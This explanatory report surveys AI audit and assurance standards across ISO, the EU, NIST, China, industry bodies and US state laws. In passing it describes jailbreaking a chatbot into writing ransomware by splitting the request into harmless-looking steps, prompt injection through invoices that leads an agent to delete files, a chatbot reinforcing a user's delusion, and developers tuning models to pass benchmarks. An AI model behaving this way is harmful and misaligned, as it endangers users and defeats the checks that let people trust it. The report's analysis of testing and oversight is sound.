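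But all 50 requests were plainly worded, and the chatbot still writes ransomware for anyone who splits the job into harmless-looking steps. The auditors may have followed the standard correctly. It requires them to check whether the company has defined a way to verify its systems and followed it. It doesn't set a refusal rate or require auditors to send the chatbot any requests.

A good auditor might ask why the test contains no disguised requests, and might reject a risk assessment this weak. But the auditor would then have to decide how many disguised requests the test needs and how many the chatbot can answer and still pass.

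As with ISO/IEC 27001, the certificate may cover only part of the business. *ISO 42001 FAQs*, from Amazon's cloud computing company, AWS, says the company's certificate covers the AI management process for a list of named services. Schellman, the firm Desai runs, issued the certificate, and an American accreditation board oversees Schellman's work. AWS tells customers that the certificate doesn't extend to them, so a company that builds a chatbot on a certified service can't call the chatbot certified.

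The standard still has some use despite these limits, because some of the failures described earlier were failures of management. At OpenAI, for example, staff let the ExploitGym test continue after the alert on 27 June. An auditor of the management system could have asked beforehand who had the authority to stop a test and whether anyone had ever used it, which testing the model could not have shown.

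Readers may mistake an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for evidence about the model. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, cites a term for this, "audit-washing", which Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined for the use of weak criteria to misrepresent a system's characteristics, performance or risks. NTIA recommended that audits at least be able to check a company's claims about its system's performance as well as its governance controls, whereas an ISO/IEC 42001 audit deals mainly with the controls.

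### Impact assessments, certifiers and tests

ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) is guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. It is closest to a criteria standard, because an auditor can compare a company's assessment with it. BSI, Britain's national standards body, says in its description, *BS ISO/IEC 42005:2025* (2025), that the guidance contains a classification of harms and benefits and an assessment template. The factors to assess include fairness, safety, security and privacy, so one assessment could cover a stolen conversation, a user's dependence on a chatbot and a rejected job applicant.

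A template like this might have helped with the health-care algorithm, if it had prompted the company to ask which patients would lose out when the software ranked people by cost. But guidance doesn't oblige a company to act on its answers. The company could describe the harm accurately, call it acceptable and release the product. An auditor could check whether the assessment left out any affected group, but would have to decide for itself how much harm is unacceptable.

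ISO/IEC 42006 sets rules for the bodies that certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems (ISO, 2025). BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) explains that the standard includes specific rules on staff competence because this certification market is new. Accreditation bodies can use the standard to assess certifiers, so a careless certifier risks losing its accreditation.

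Official bodies in several countries already rely on these documents. Singapore has adopted 42006 as a national standard (Singapore Standards eShop, *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025*, 2025). BSI reports that it was the first certifier to get British accreditation for 42001 (*ISO/IEC 42001*). Rules for people who audit AI management are therefore fairly mature. But these rules concern audits of management systems, so a firm could meet them without employing anyone who can trick a chatbot into writing malware.

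ISO says certifiers can combine 42006 with a wider scheme for certifying AI products. ISO/IEC 42007 gives guidance on designing such schemes. DIN Media's *ISO/IEC DIS 42007:2026-08* (2026) lists it as a draft from August 2026. Whoever designs a scheme for chatbots will still have to choose the tests and the pass marks.

The ISO/IEC 42119 series covers the testing of AI systems. An auditor could follow it to test a system, or use it as criteria for judging how the developer tested it. Part 2, published in November 2025, applies an older series on software testing to AI (ISO, 2025). Testers identify the risks of a system and its development, then choose methods to suit those risks. Part 3, which is in draft, covers verification and validation, including simulation and mathematical proof (ISO, 2026).

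The parts that matter most for the chatbot are less complete. Part 7 would cover red-teaming, from choosing methods of attack to documenting and reporting the findings, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* (2025), the Serbian standards institute's entry for the project. Work on it began in April 2025, and in August 2026 Germany's standards body still listed it as an approved project without a finished text. Part 8 would cover systems that generate text from written prompts. ISO says it includes safety, red-teaming and ways of interpreting results, but in June 2026 it was still only a working group's draft.

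For now, an auditor can use the series to plan a general test of the chatbot but has to invent most of the details of an attack on it. Psychological harm has even less coverage. The Luxembourg list includes a planned standard on AI-enhanced nudging, ISO/IEC 25029, which might help auditors assess manipulation, but nothing specifically about delusions, self-harm or emotional dependence.

### Europe's harmonised standards

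A *harmonised standard* is a European standard that companies can follow to show that they comply with an EU law. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the process for the AI Act. The Commission requests a standard, European standards bodies write it, and the Commission checks it against the law. If the Commission approves the standard, it cites it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard meets the matching legal requirements, unless they can show otherwise. Companies may comply in other ways, but they don't get this presumption.

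The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and electrotechnical standards, to write standards for *high-risk* AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The request covers ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment (checking that a system meets the requirements).

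The work is badly late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the May 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed it, and then missed a revised one of August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted emergency measures aimed at finishing by the end of 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that if national members respond well to a draft during its consultation, the committees can publish it without a final vote. They will deal with any comments in the next version.

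This saves time but creates a problem for auditors, because a standard could be published with known faults, and a company that passed under the first version might soon have to change its procedures. The alternative was to let the law apply without standards, which would have left each auditor to interpret the law alone.

EU legislators also postponed parts of the law. Regulation 2026/1744, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), is dated 8 July 2026 and came into force on 27 July. The rules for high-risk uses such as hiring will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The rules for AI inside regulated products, such as machinery, will apply from 2 August 2028 instead of August 2027.

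By late October 2026 one harmonised standard, EN 18286, had appeared in the Official Journal. It sets requirements for a quality management system at companies that provide high-risk AI. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control throughout a system's life.

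The Commission wanted a new standard because the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 don't match the quality management system that the AI Act requires. BSI's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) gives the example of a strategy for complying with the law, including conformity assessment, which the Act requires and 42001 doesn't supply. But 42001 has also become a European standard, as iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026) records. A company can therefore be certified to a European standard on AI management without being presumed to comply with the AI Act.

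EN 18286, a quality management standard, has the same basic limitation as 42001. An auditor can confirm that the maker of a résumé-screening tool has a written procedure for bias tests, follows it before every release and investigates complaints. But if the latest test gave women an impact ratio of 0.7, the auditor can't use the standard to decide whether the tool should go on sale.

The standards that might help an auditor judge the tool itself were unfinished in July 2026. Drafts on bias, datasets, cybersecurity and conformity assessment were still in development, and the draft on risk management, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), had gone out for consultation in May. The committee had published EN 18274, a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but an ethicist may not know how to audit.

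Even a complete set of standards wouldn't bring outside auditors to most high-risk systems. Under the AI Act, for example, the maker of a hiring tool assesses its own compliance. Makers of some biometric systems, such as those that identify people remotely, can do the same only if they have fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, an assessor designated by a government must check the system. Finishing the standards could therefore reduce the number of outside assessments of biometric systems, though the remaining ones should be more consistent.

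The 2026 amendments may also help auditors. If a company turns someone else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access for testing. Employers in New York often lack this kind of access to their vendors' tools. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so providers may be able to avoid it with a sentence in their terms of use.

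Private organisations write these standards. A non-governmental organisation complained to the European Ombudsman, the EU's watchdog on maladministration, that the process wasn't transparent or inclusive enough. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of the standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies to be more open.

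Openness also matters to the people who rely on audits. The accountants' standard ISAE 3000 requires that users of an audit report have access to the criteria. ISO charges 159 Swiss francs for the 31-page ISO/IEC 42006. A hospital can afford that, but the price may deter a rejected job applicant who wants to check how auditors qualify.

### What the EU Code asks of external evaluators

None of the ten requested standards covers frontier models as such. According to the European Parliament, as of October 2026 the Commission hadn't asked anyone to write harmonised standards for general-purpose models. The Commission directs developers to the Code of Practice instead. The Code is voluntary and gives no presumption of conformity, so a developer who follows it has less legal protection than the maker of a hiring tool who follows EN 18286.

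The Code is the only document discussed here that asks developers to have outsiders test frontier models. For each systemic risk, signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test the model in addition to their own staff. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and suitable information security, and the developer has to give them enough access, information and time. After release, signatories also give some external evaluators free access to the model, including its most capable version and the version with the fewest safeguards.

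A developer can skip outside testing only if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and found none. In the second case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

The second exception is sensible because good evaluators are scarce, but a developer might also find none because it offered low fees and short deadlines. To check that an exception was genuine, an auditor would need to see the call for evaluators, the terms offered and the reasons for rejecting each candidate. The Code doesn't name a body to certify evaluators, so the developer initially decides who is qualified.

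The external evaluators do less than auditors would, because they don't have to judge whether the developer has kept to the rest of the Code. In effect, the Code combines a criteria standard for developers with the beginnings of procedure and auditor standards. But the developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, so an auditor would still have to invent a way of deciding whether they are strict enough.

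### NIST's framework and testing guidance

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is a voluntary criteria standard with four parts. An organisation should *govern* its AI by assigning responsibilities, *map* the context in which a system will operate, *measure* the risks and *manage* them. The framework recommends regular assessments by independent assessors or by internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system, so a company can follow it without hiring outsiders.

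A supplement for generative AI, published in July 2024, is more specific about harms. It lists 12 risks, including help with offensive cyber operations, harmful bias, and over-reliance on or emotional entanglement with AI. The supplement covers the cases of the ransomware chatbot and the lonely user better than most official documents do. But it mainly suggests actions for managing the risks, so an auditor would have to turn a suggestion such as "test for over-reliance" into questions, a scoring method and a passing threshold.

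NIST and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation have since worked on measurement methods. In January 2026 they released a draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, which covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. It works as a procedure standard for one kind of evaluation. It could stop two auditors from getting different figures because they allowed the model different numbers of attempts. It wouldn't give them a pass mark, and they would need other guidance for red-teaming, experiments on people and interviews with staff.

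The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) suggests why official bodies have found it easier to write standards for management than for results. Evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build, and there is little agreement on the main risks or how they might arise. As a result, a standards committee can agree that a company should test its chatbot long before it can agree on which test to use.

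### China's numerical pass marks

Chinese standards bodies have been much more willing to specify numerical requirements. Technical Committee 260, which writes the country's cybersecurity standards, issued basic security requirements for generative AI services in February 2024. A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

The 2024 document lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "core socialist values", discriminatory content, commercial violations, infringement of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The infringements include content that harms someone's mental health. The document therefore covers some psychological and economic harm, along with political content that a Western safety standard would be unlikely to ban.

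China's security standard for generative AI services requires a provider to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks that the standard lists. In an assessment, testers draw at least 1,000 of these questions at random, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. They draw at least 300 more from a bank of questions that the model should refuse, and it must refuse at least 95% of them. They also draw at least 300 questions that the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of them.

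If the ransomware requests had come from the refusal bank, the chatbot that refused 940 of 1,000 would have failed by one percentage point. An auditor could reach that verdict without guessing what the authorities wanted. The limit on needless refusals also prevents a developer from passing with a chatbot that refuses everything.

The numbers are less precise than they look. A chatbot that refuses 285 of 300 questions passes with exactly 95%, but its true refusal rate on such questions could plausibly be from about 92% to 97%. The provider also builds the question banks, so it could write easy questions or train the model on them. An auditor would do better to write new questions and keep them secret.

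The document's biggest gap is in security. It tells providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people or copy itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons, but it sets no test for any of these. A 95% pass mark would make little sense for them, since a model that gave useful help with one in 20 requests to make a biological weapon would be extremely dangerous. The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, discusses misuse for weapons and loss of control in more detail, but it is a framework rather than a test.

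The T in "GB/T" means the standard is recommended, not compulsory. Providers still have strong reasons to follow it. Services offered to the public that could influence opinion have to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, and the committee wrote the 2024 requirements for use in these assessments. China sets pass marks but doesn't require an independent auditor, so a provider can carry out the assessment itself or hire someone else.

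NTIA found in 2024 that the people it consulted disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before there were agreed criteria for everything. The Chinese requirements show that a government can set criteria without waiting for researchers to agree. Even an arbitrary number lets different auditors reach the same verdict, and a regulator can revise it later. But it gives developers a reason to work on the measured failures and neglect the others, which in the Chinese case include cyberattacks and weapons.

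### Programmes in Singapore and Britain

Singapore and Britain have worked more on developing the practice of assurance than on setting limits. Singapore launched AI Verify in 2022 as a voluntary testing framework with software tools. It combines checks of a company's processes with technical tests, such as those for fairness and robustness, under 11 principles. It doesn't set ethical standards or guarantee that a tested system is safe. Singapore has matched it to NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, so a company can use some of the same evidence for all three.

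In 2025 Singapore also ran a pilot that paired 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms to test real applications, not just the underlying models. Testers can learn from the results which methods work, but each pair designed its tests for one application, so a good result for one application is weak evidence about another. Singapore followed the pilot with a longer-running sandbox for such tests.

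In September 2025 the British government published its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*. It planned an £11 million fund for new assurance methods and a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for people who assess AI. These are the beginnings of a standard for auditors. The government held off on a general scheme to accredit AI assurance firms, partly because the technical standards for judging them were immature. Certifiers could be accredited for ISO/IEC 42001 because they already had a published standard to work from.

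Neither programme would give the chatbot a pass or a fail. A Singaporean tester would have to agree the limits with the company, and even a very well-trained British assessor would have to choose them. The British programme does more to build trust in assessors, while the Singaporean one does more to show which tests are practical. Auditors need both that trust and practical tests, so it makes sense to run programmes like these while better criteria are missing.

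### Coverage by kind of standard and type of harm

The table lists the main official documents that would help with each kind of harm. General documents such as ISO/IEC 42001 appear in several places because a company can apply them to any risk it identifies.

| Kind of standard | Security harm | Psychological harm | Economic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework for management; the EU Code, with limits chosen by the developer; no Chinese pass mark for malware or weapons | NIST's supplement on over-reliance and emotional entanglement; the EU Code on large-scale manipulation; Chinese pass marks for harmful content | EN 18286 for the management of high-risk uses such as hiring; Chinese pass marks for discriminatory content; European bias standard in draft; nothing for job losses |
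| Procedure | ISO/IEC 42119-2 for testing in general; NIST's draft on benchmarks; ISO's red-teaming part unfinished | ISO/IEC 42119-2 in general; nothing specific to long conversations or vulnerable users | ISO/IEC 42119-2 in general; AI Verify's fairness tests; European conformity assessment standard in draft |
| Auditor | ISO/IEC 42006 for certifiers of management systems; the EU Code's rules on external evaluators | ISO/IEC 42006 for management systems; the EU Code for manipulation only; no clinical qualifications | ISO/IEC 42006 for management systems; nothing specific to audits of hiring or lending |

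## Standards and plans from industry, insurers and non-profits

Most official standards cover how a company manages AI. Private organisations have gone further in testing the AI products themselves, and companies already use some of these private standards.

### AIUC-1 and its pairing with SOC 2

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies agents and sells insurance for them. AIUC announced $15 million in funding in July 2025. Its investors include Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic.

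The standard covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. Desai's firm became its first authorised auditor in February 2026. According to Schellman (2026), the firm collects evidence about the audited company's controls, while AIUC tests the agent every quarter and issues the certificate.

KPMG (2026) reports that one of its own products went through more than 900 technical tests, including tests for invented answers, unsafe content and prompt injection, so only some of the tests covered each fault. If 200 of them were prompt injection attacks and all 200 failed, an auditor could claim only that fewer than about 1.5% of such attacks succeed. A criminal who hid instructions in 1,000 invoices might still succeed up to about 15 times.

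AIUC also revises the standard every quarter to reflect new research and incidents, according to Sensiba, an accounting firm provisionally accredited to audit against it. But if the maker of a bookkeeping agent replaced the underlying model the day after a test, customers could rely on an outdated result for the rest of the quarter.

In October 2026 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which is responsible for SOC 2, announced a joint offering with AIUC, which Desai describes as a SOC 2 examination paired with AIUC-1 certification. The pairing could combine checks that can't replace each other. For the bookkeeping agent, the SOC 2 examiner might check who can change the agent's permissions, and a technical tester might hide an instruction in an invoice to see whether the agent deletes the client's files.

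The offering is still in a pilot, and a full launch is expected in early 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. The SOC 2 criteria may also change, because the AICPA is taking comments on a revision until 15 January (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026).

The partners call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). Its independence is open to question, because AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificates and accredits the auditors, and no outside body accredits AIUC. An insurer has a reason to be strict, because it may have to pay when a certified agent loses a customer's money. That reason is weaker if other insurers carry most of the risk, and it doesn't apply to harms that nobody claims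 for.

An AIUC-1 certificate also covers only the certified product. It is not evidence about the security of the company that trained the underlying model or about models the company uses only internally.

### AILuminate and its relative grades

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium supported by its members, many of which are technology companies. It publishes AILuminate, a set of safety benchmarks for chatbots. In *AILuminate*, Ghosh, Frase and colleagues (2025) describe an open development process with participants from several fields. The benchmarks use prompts designed to elicit dangerous, illegal or undesirable replies in 12 categories, including violent crime, weapons, and suicide and self-harm.

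Version 1.0 has 12,000 public prompts for practice and 12,000 private ones for the official test, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. A group of AI models classifies which replies break the benchmark's rules. The percentage of violations determines the grade for each category and overall, on a scale of Poor, Fair, Good, Very Good and Excellent.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* explains that most of the grades compare a chatbot with reference models, chosen from the safest of the small models with fairly open licences. In version 1.0, a chatbot is Good if its violation rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate. It is Very Good below that range, Fair above it up to three times the reference rate, and Poor beyond that. Only Excellent has a fixed threshold, of fewer than 1 violation in 1,000 replies.

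If the reference models break the rules in 2% of replies and a chatbot does so in 1.2%, the ratio is 0.6 and the chatbot is graded Good. If MLCommons later switches to reference models with a rate of 0.6%, the ratio becomes 2 and the same chatbot is only Fair. Grading against other models puts pressure on developers to keep up with the field, and it spares MLCommons from deciding what level of safety is enough. But a hospital can't conclude from a grade of Good that a chatbot is safe for its patients, because the reference models might not be safe enough either.

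Version 1.0 of the MLCommons benchmark covered only single exchanges in English text, according to AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024). It would therefore miss a chatbot that reinforces a delusion over 200 messages, or one that writes ransomware in harmless-looking steps. MLCommons has since added French and published a draft benchmark that measures how much worse a system does when testers try to bypass its safeguards, including with images.

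Developers can also practise for the test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* describes a practice version that uses the same private judging models and closely approximates the official result. Developers may use practice results internally but can't publish them under the MLCommons name. A developer can therefore keep practising until it expects a good grade. Secret prompts make it harder to memorise answers, but a developer could still tune its chatbot to suit the judging models. MLCommons advises people not to rely on the benchmark alone.

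### Guidance for outside assessors of frontier models

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Member companies fund it. Its guidance on third-party assessment describes three ways a developer can use outsiders.

*Confirmation* means checking the developer's work. An assessor might rerun the 1,000 ransomware requests, examine whether they were a fair test, or check whether the developer's conclusion follows from the results, as METR did with Anthropic's sabotage report. In a *robustness* assessment, outsiders use their own methods, such as new ways of disguising a request. *Supplementation* means adding to the developer's staff, for example by bringing in a malware expert to design tests.

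The Frontier Model Forum gives practical advice on all three. It warns reviewers about developers who treat a lack of evidence as proof of safety, and points out that documents describe how a safeguard should work, which may differ from how it does work. Supplementation is separate from auditing, and an expert who designed a test should not later audit it. The guidance also allows a developer's own staff, who are not a third party, to carry out some robustness assessments if they are independent enough of the team that ran the original tests.

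The guidance covers the assessment of frontier models but not wider auditing or compliance with regulations. It describes what member companies do or have considered "rather than prescribed standards", so an auditor can't find a developer in breach of it. Developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deep the work goes, and assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary". Brundage and colleagues, by contrast, want auditors to have deep access. The Forum acknowledges that the field still needs accreditation, standard methods, rules on access and sustainable funding.

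Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026, when *Frontier AI Auditing* came out. AVERI is a non-profit that studies and promotes frontier AI audits but doesn't carry them out. The AI Assurance Levels are its best-known proposal.

AVERI had raised about $7.5 million by its launch. Its funders include the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, AIUC, and some current and former employees of frontier AI companies. Unlike METR, AVERI accepts donations from such employees, but the conflict of interest is less serious because AVERI doesn't issue verdicts on their employers. AIUC could gain business if governments or insurers adopted AVERI's ideas.

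The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluators and research organisations including Transluce, METR and RAND, formed in late 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, independence and transparency. A common minimum makes it easier for an evaluator to refuse a developer's poor terms, because other members should refuse them too, though the developer could still hire a firm outside the group. AEF-1 also leaves the choice of tests to the evaluator, so two evaluators who follow it could produce results that aren't comparable.

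### From Hassabis's proposal to a planned standards authority

None of these organisations can require a frontier developer to do anything. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for American brokerage firms, inspects the firms and punishes violations. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that the industry pays for FINRA and that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, supervises it.

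The body would cover frontier models, open or closed, from the United States and abroad. It would test them for dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity risks and safeguards that people can bypass (PYMNTS's *Google DeepMind Chief Calls for US-Led Body to Test Frontier AI Models*). Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, broadly agreed with him. All three wanted outside testing before release and a body that could limit access to models it considered too dangerous.

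The government's part in the plan then stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The heads of Meta and Nvidia had opposed the idea, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves first (李, *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*).

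In September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead with a safety body without government oversight. They hoped to launch it, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), by early 2027. According to 李, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how companies should keep their voluntary safety commitments, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether SAFA would run its own tests, which might duplicate the work of the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They didn't expect its first assessments to cover Meta or many developers of open models.

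The comparison with FINRA makes this plan look stronger than it is. Most brokerages have to join FINRA to deal with the public, and the SEC can reject FINRA's rules. A developer that disliked a SAFA rule could presumably leave. Stan notes that nobody has set out what enforcement powers SAFA would have.

### A supervisor for auditors and a board for their standards

SAFA would write standards for developers as well as certify auditors. A body modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) would focus on auditors. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 through the post-Enron law that restricted auditors' consulting work. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, writes auditing standards, inspects samples of finished audits, and can fine or bar firms. Most of its money comes from compulsory fees on listed companies, so an audit firm can't cut off its funding after a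 bad inspection.

An AI version could select some audits of frontier developers, rerun part of the testing and read the interview notes. The Comptroller's review of New York's hiring-tool audits supports the idea, because it found problems that the city's own department had missed.

*What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) describes Elon Musk's suggestion that leading American and Chinese developers test each other's models before release. Competitors have a motive to find faults, but a company may be lenient if it expects its rival to test its next model, or may exaggerate a fault to delay the rival's launch. American accounting firms, which largely reviewed one another before 2002, offer a discouraging precedent. Deloitte reviewed Arthur Andersen's quality controls in 2001 and gave the firm a clean report at about the time Enron collapsed.

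A supervisor could punish an auditor for never interviewing the developer's engineers, but punishing one for passing a dangerous chatbot would be much harder if no standard defined "dangerous".

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) proposes a permanent board to write and update audit methods. It argues that publishing more standards without such a board is actively harmful, because fixed standards go out of date as AI quickly changes, and because companies can ignore the growing number of standards or choose whichever suits them.

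The argument about obsolescence applies less to AIUC-1, which is updated quarterly, than to a document that a committee revises every few years. The argument about inconsistency is harder to answer. One developer might advertise an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a grade from AILuminate, while another has AIUC-1 certification and an evaluation under AEF-1. A buyer can't use these to tell which developer is safer, even though they don't contradict each other. A board would help only if regulators, insurers or large customers insisted on its standards, because otherwise it would just add another set.

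Frequent updates also make results harder to compare over time. Suppose a chatbot scores 95% on the March version of a test and 91% on the June version. The chatbot may have got worse, or the test may have got harder. The board could ask auditors to run both versions in June. If the chatbot still scores 95% on the March version, the test got harder.

### Whether companies should write their own test

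If SAFA's founders had chatbots that refused 94% of disguised ransomware requests, they could set the pass mark at 90% and all pass without improving anything. They could also require expensive security measures that they already have and smaller rivals can't afford. According to 李, some people in the industry fear that SAFA will become a barrier to competitors, especially developers of open models. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation is not enough for AI.

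The plan to certify auditors may be the most worrying part, because auditors' largest potential clients would help decide who can work as an auditor.

Supporters reply that developers know the technology best. A committee without developers' engineers could easily write a rule about access to model weights that nobody can follow safely. Hassabis wants testing to be "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". Google DeepMind and Anthropic also argue that shared industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could prevent a race to the bottom (Borak (2026), in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*). A developer that spends three months on safety tests falls less far behind its rivals if they have to do the same.

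Another reply is that an imperfect standard is better than waiting for a government that may not act. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* calls Hassabis's offer self-serving but argues that standards could serve the public if governments made them enforceable.

These replies justify giving developers a large role in procedure standards, such as how to test a model without leaking its weights, but not letting them set the pass mark or control who may audit them. Neither of those decisions depends on knowledge that only developers have. SAFA could give those decisions to a board with an independent majority, publish its drafts and the objections to them, and have outsiders write the test questions in secret.

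Even a fair test may change little if failing has no consequences. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She wants measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders when safety checks fail, a clear division of responsibilities and a duty to fix what the testers find. A voluntary body could write the first three into its rules, but a developer could avoid the duty to fix faults by leaving, unless the law or the developer's customers required membership.

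## Laws and pledges that require audits before a standard exists

In 2026, American lawmakers began to require AI audits, or to prepare for them, before a standard existed. Illinois ordered large frontier developers to hire auditors, while California and Virginia started with rules for the auditors. Six companies also promised the White House they would bring in outside auditors.

| Instrument | Who must have an audit | Against what | By whom | How often | What becomes public |
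|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | The law's duties, which include following a safety framework the developer writes | An independent third party | Every year | Audit results, under the law's publication rules; the framework; reports on new models |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Nobody yet | Standards still to come | Registered auditors and designated verifiers | No schedule | No audit reports yet |
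| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | Licensed verifiers, if a later law creates them | No schedule | No audit reports yet |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Nobody; developers must disclose | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | The developer's safety framework |
| White House accord | The six signatories, voluntarily | Whether the company's own controls work | An independent auditor or evaluator hired by the company | Not fixed | No report among the listed commitments |

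### Illinois orders the audits

SB 315, enacted in July, is the first US state law to require third-party audits of large frontier developers, according to MLex (2026). Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI* summarises the law, under which a developer must publish, implement and annually update a framework that covers catastrophic risks, cybersecurity and internal governance. The developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, and a transparency report before it releases a new or modified frontier model. The law also has rules on access for the annual audit and on keeping and publishing the results.

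Some of these duties are easy to audit. If a developer released a model on 3 June and published its transparency report on 20 June, any competent auditor would find the same breach. It is much harder to decide whether the developer's precautions against ransomware are good enough. The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but one firm could take that to mean the accountants' ISAE 3000 and another the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1.

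OpenAI and Anthropic backed the law, arguing that more capable systems need new standards. An audit also poses less risk to a developer that writes much of what the auditor will check.

### California and Virginia start with the auditors

The two laws that Governor Newsom signed in September create rules and institutions that later laws can use, but they don't require any developer to have an audit. SB 813 deals with *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private assessors that a government designates to check AI systems against approved standards. AB 1405 sets up a state register of AI auditors, with rules on independence, transparency and integrity, and bans anyone unregistered from offering or conducting an AI audit.

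The version of SB 813 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed in July would have created a seven-member commission to write the standards. Under the final law, the state's Government Operations Agency instead convenes working groups of stakeholders to establish standards and procedures for IVOs.

The July version also distinguished a minimum compliance standard, which would test whether a system met state law, from an advanced safety standard, which would test whether it substantially exceeded that minimum. For a children's chatbot, the minimum standard might require sessions to end after an hour, as SB 1119 does, and the advanced standard might require the product to recognise nearly all conversations in which a child is in danger. The agency should keep this distinction, because otherwise a parent could mistake a certificate of legal compliance for evidence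 of unusually good protection.

The register gives California some power over auditors, since a firm that loses its registration can no longer sell audits there. The work the register covers depends on how "audit" is defined. The definition in the July version of SB 813 included only checks of compliance with state law and assessments against an advanced standard, which would leave out most red-teaming. AB 1405 will also determine which of SB 1119's two audit sections applies to companion chatbots.

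Virginia is at an earlier stage and cannot license IVOs or require audits until legislators pass a further bill. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to recommend legislation for licensing IVOs, under either an existing agency or a new one. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

### Disclosure laws that an audit could attach to

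California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework on their websites and comply with it. New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach. A company that violates its own framework can therefore break the law, but neither act requires it to hire an outsider to check whether it complies.

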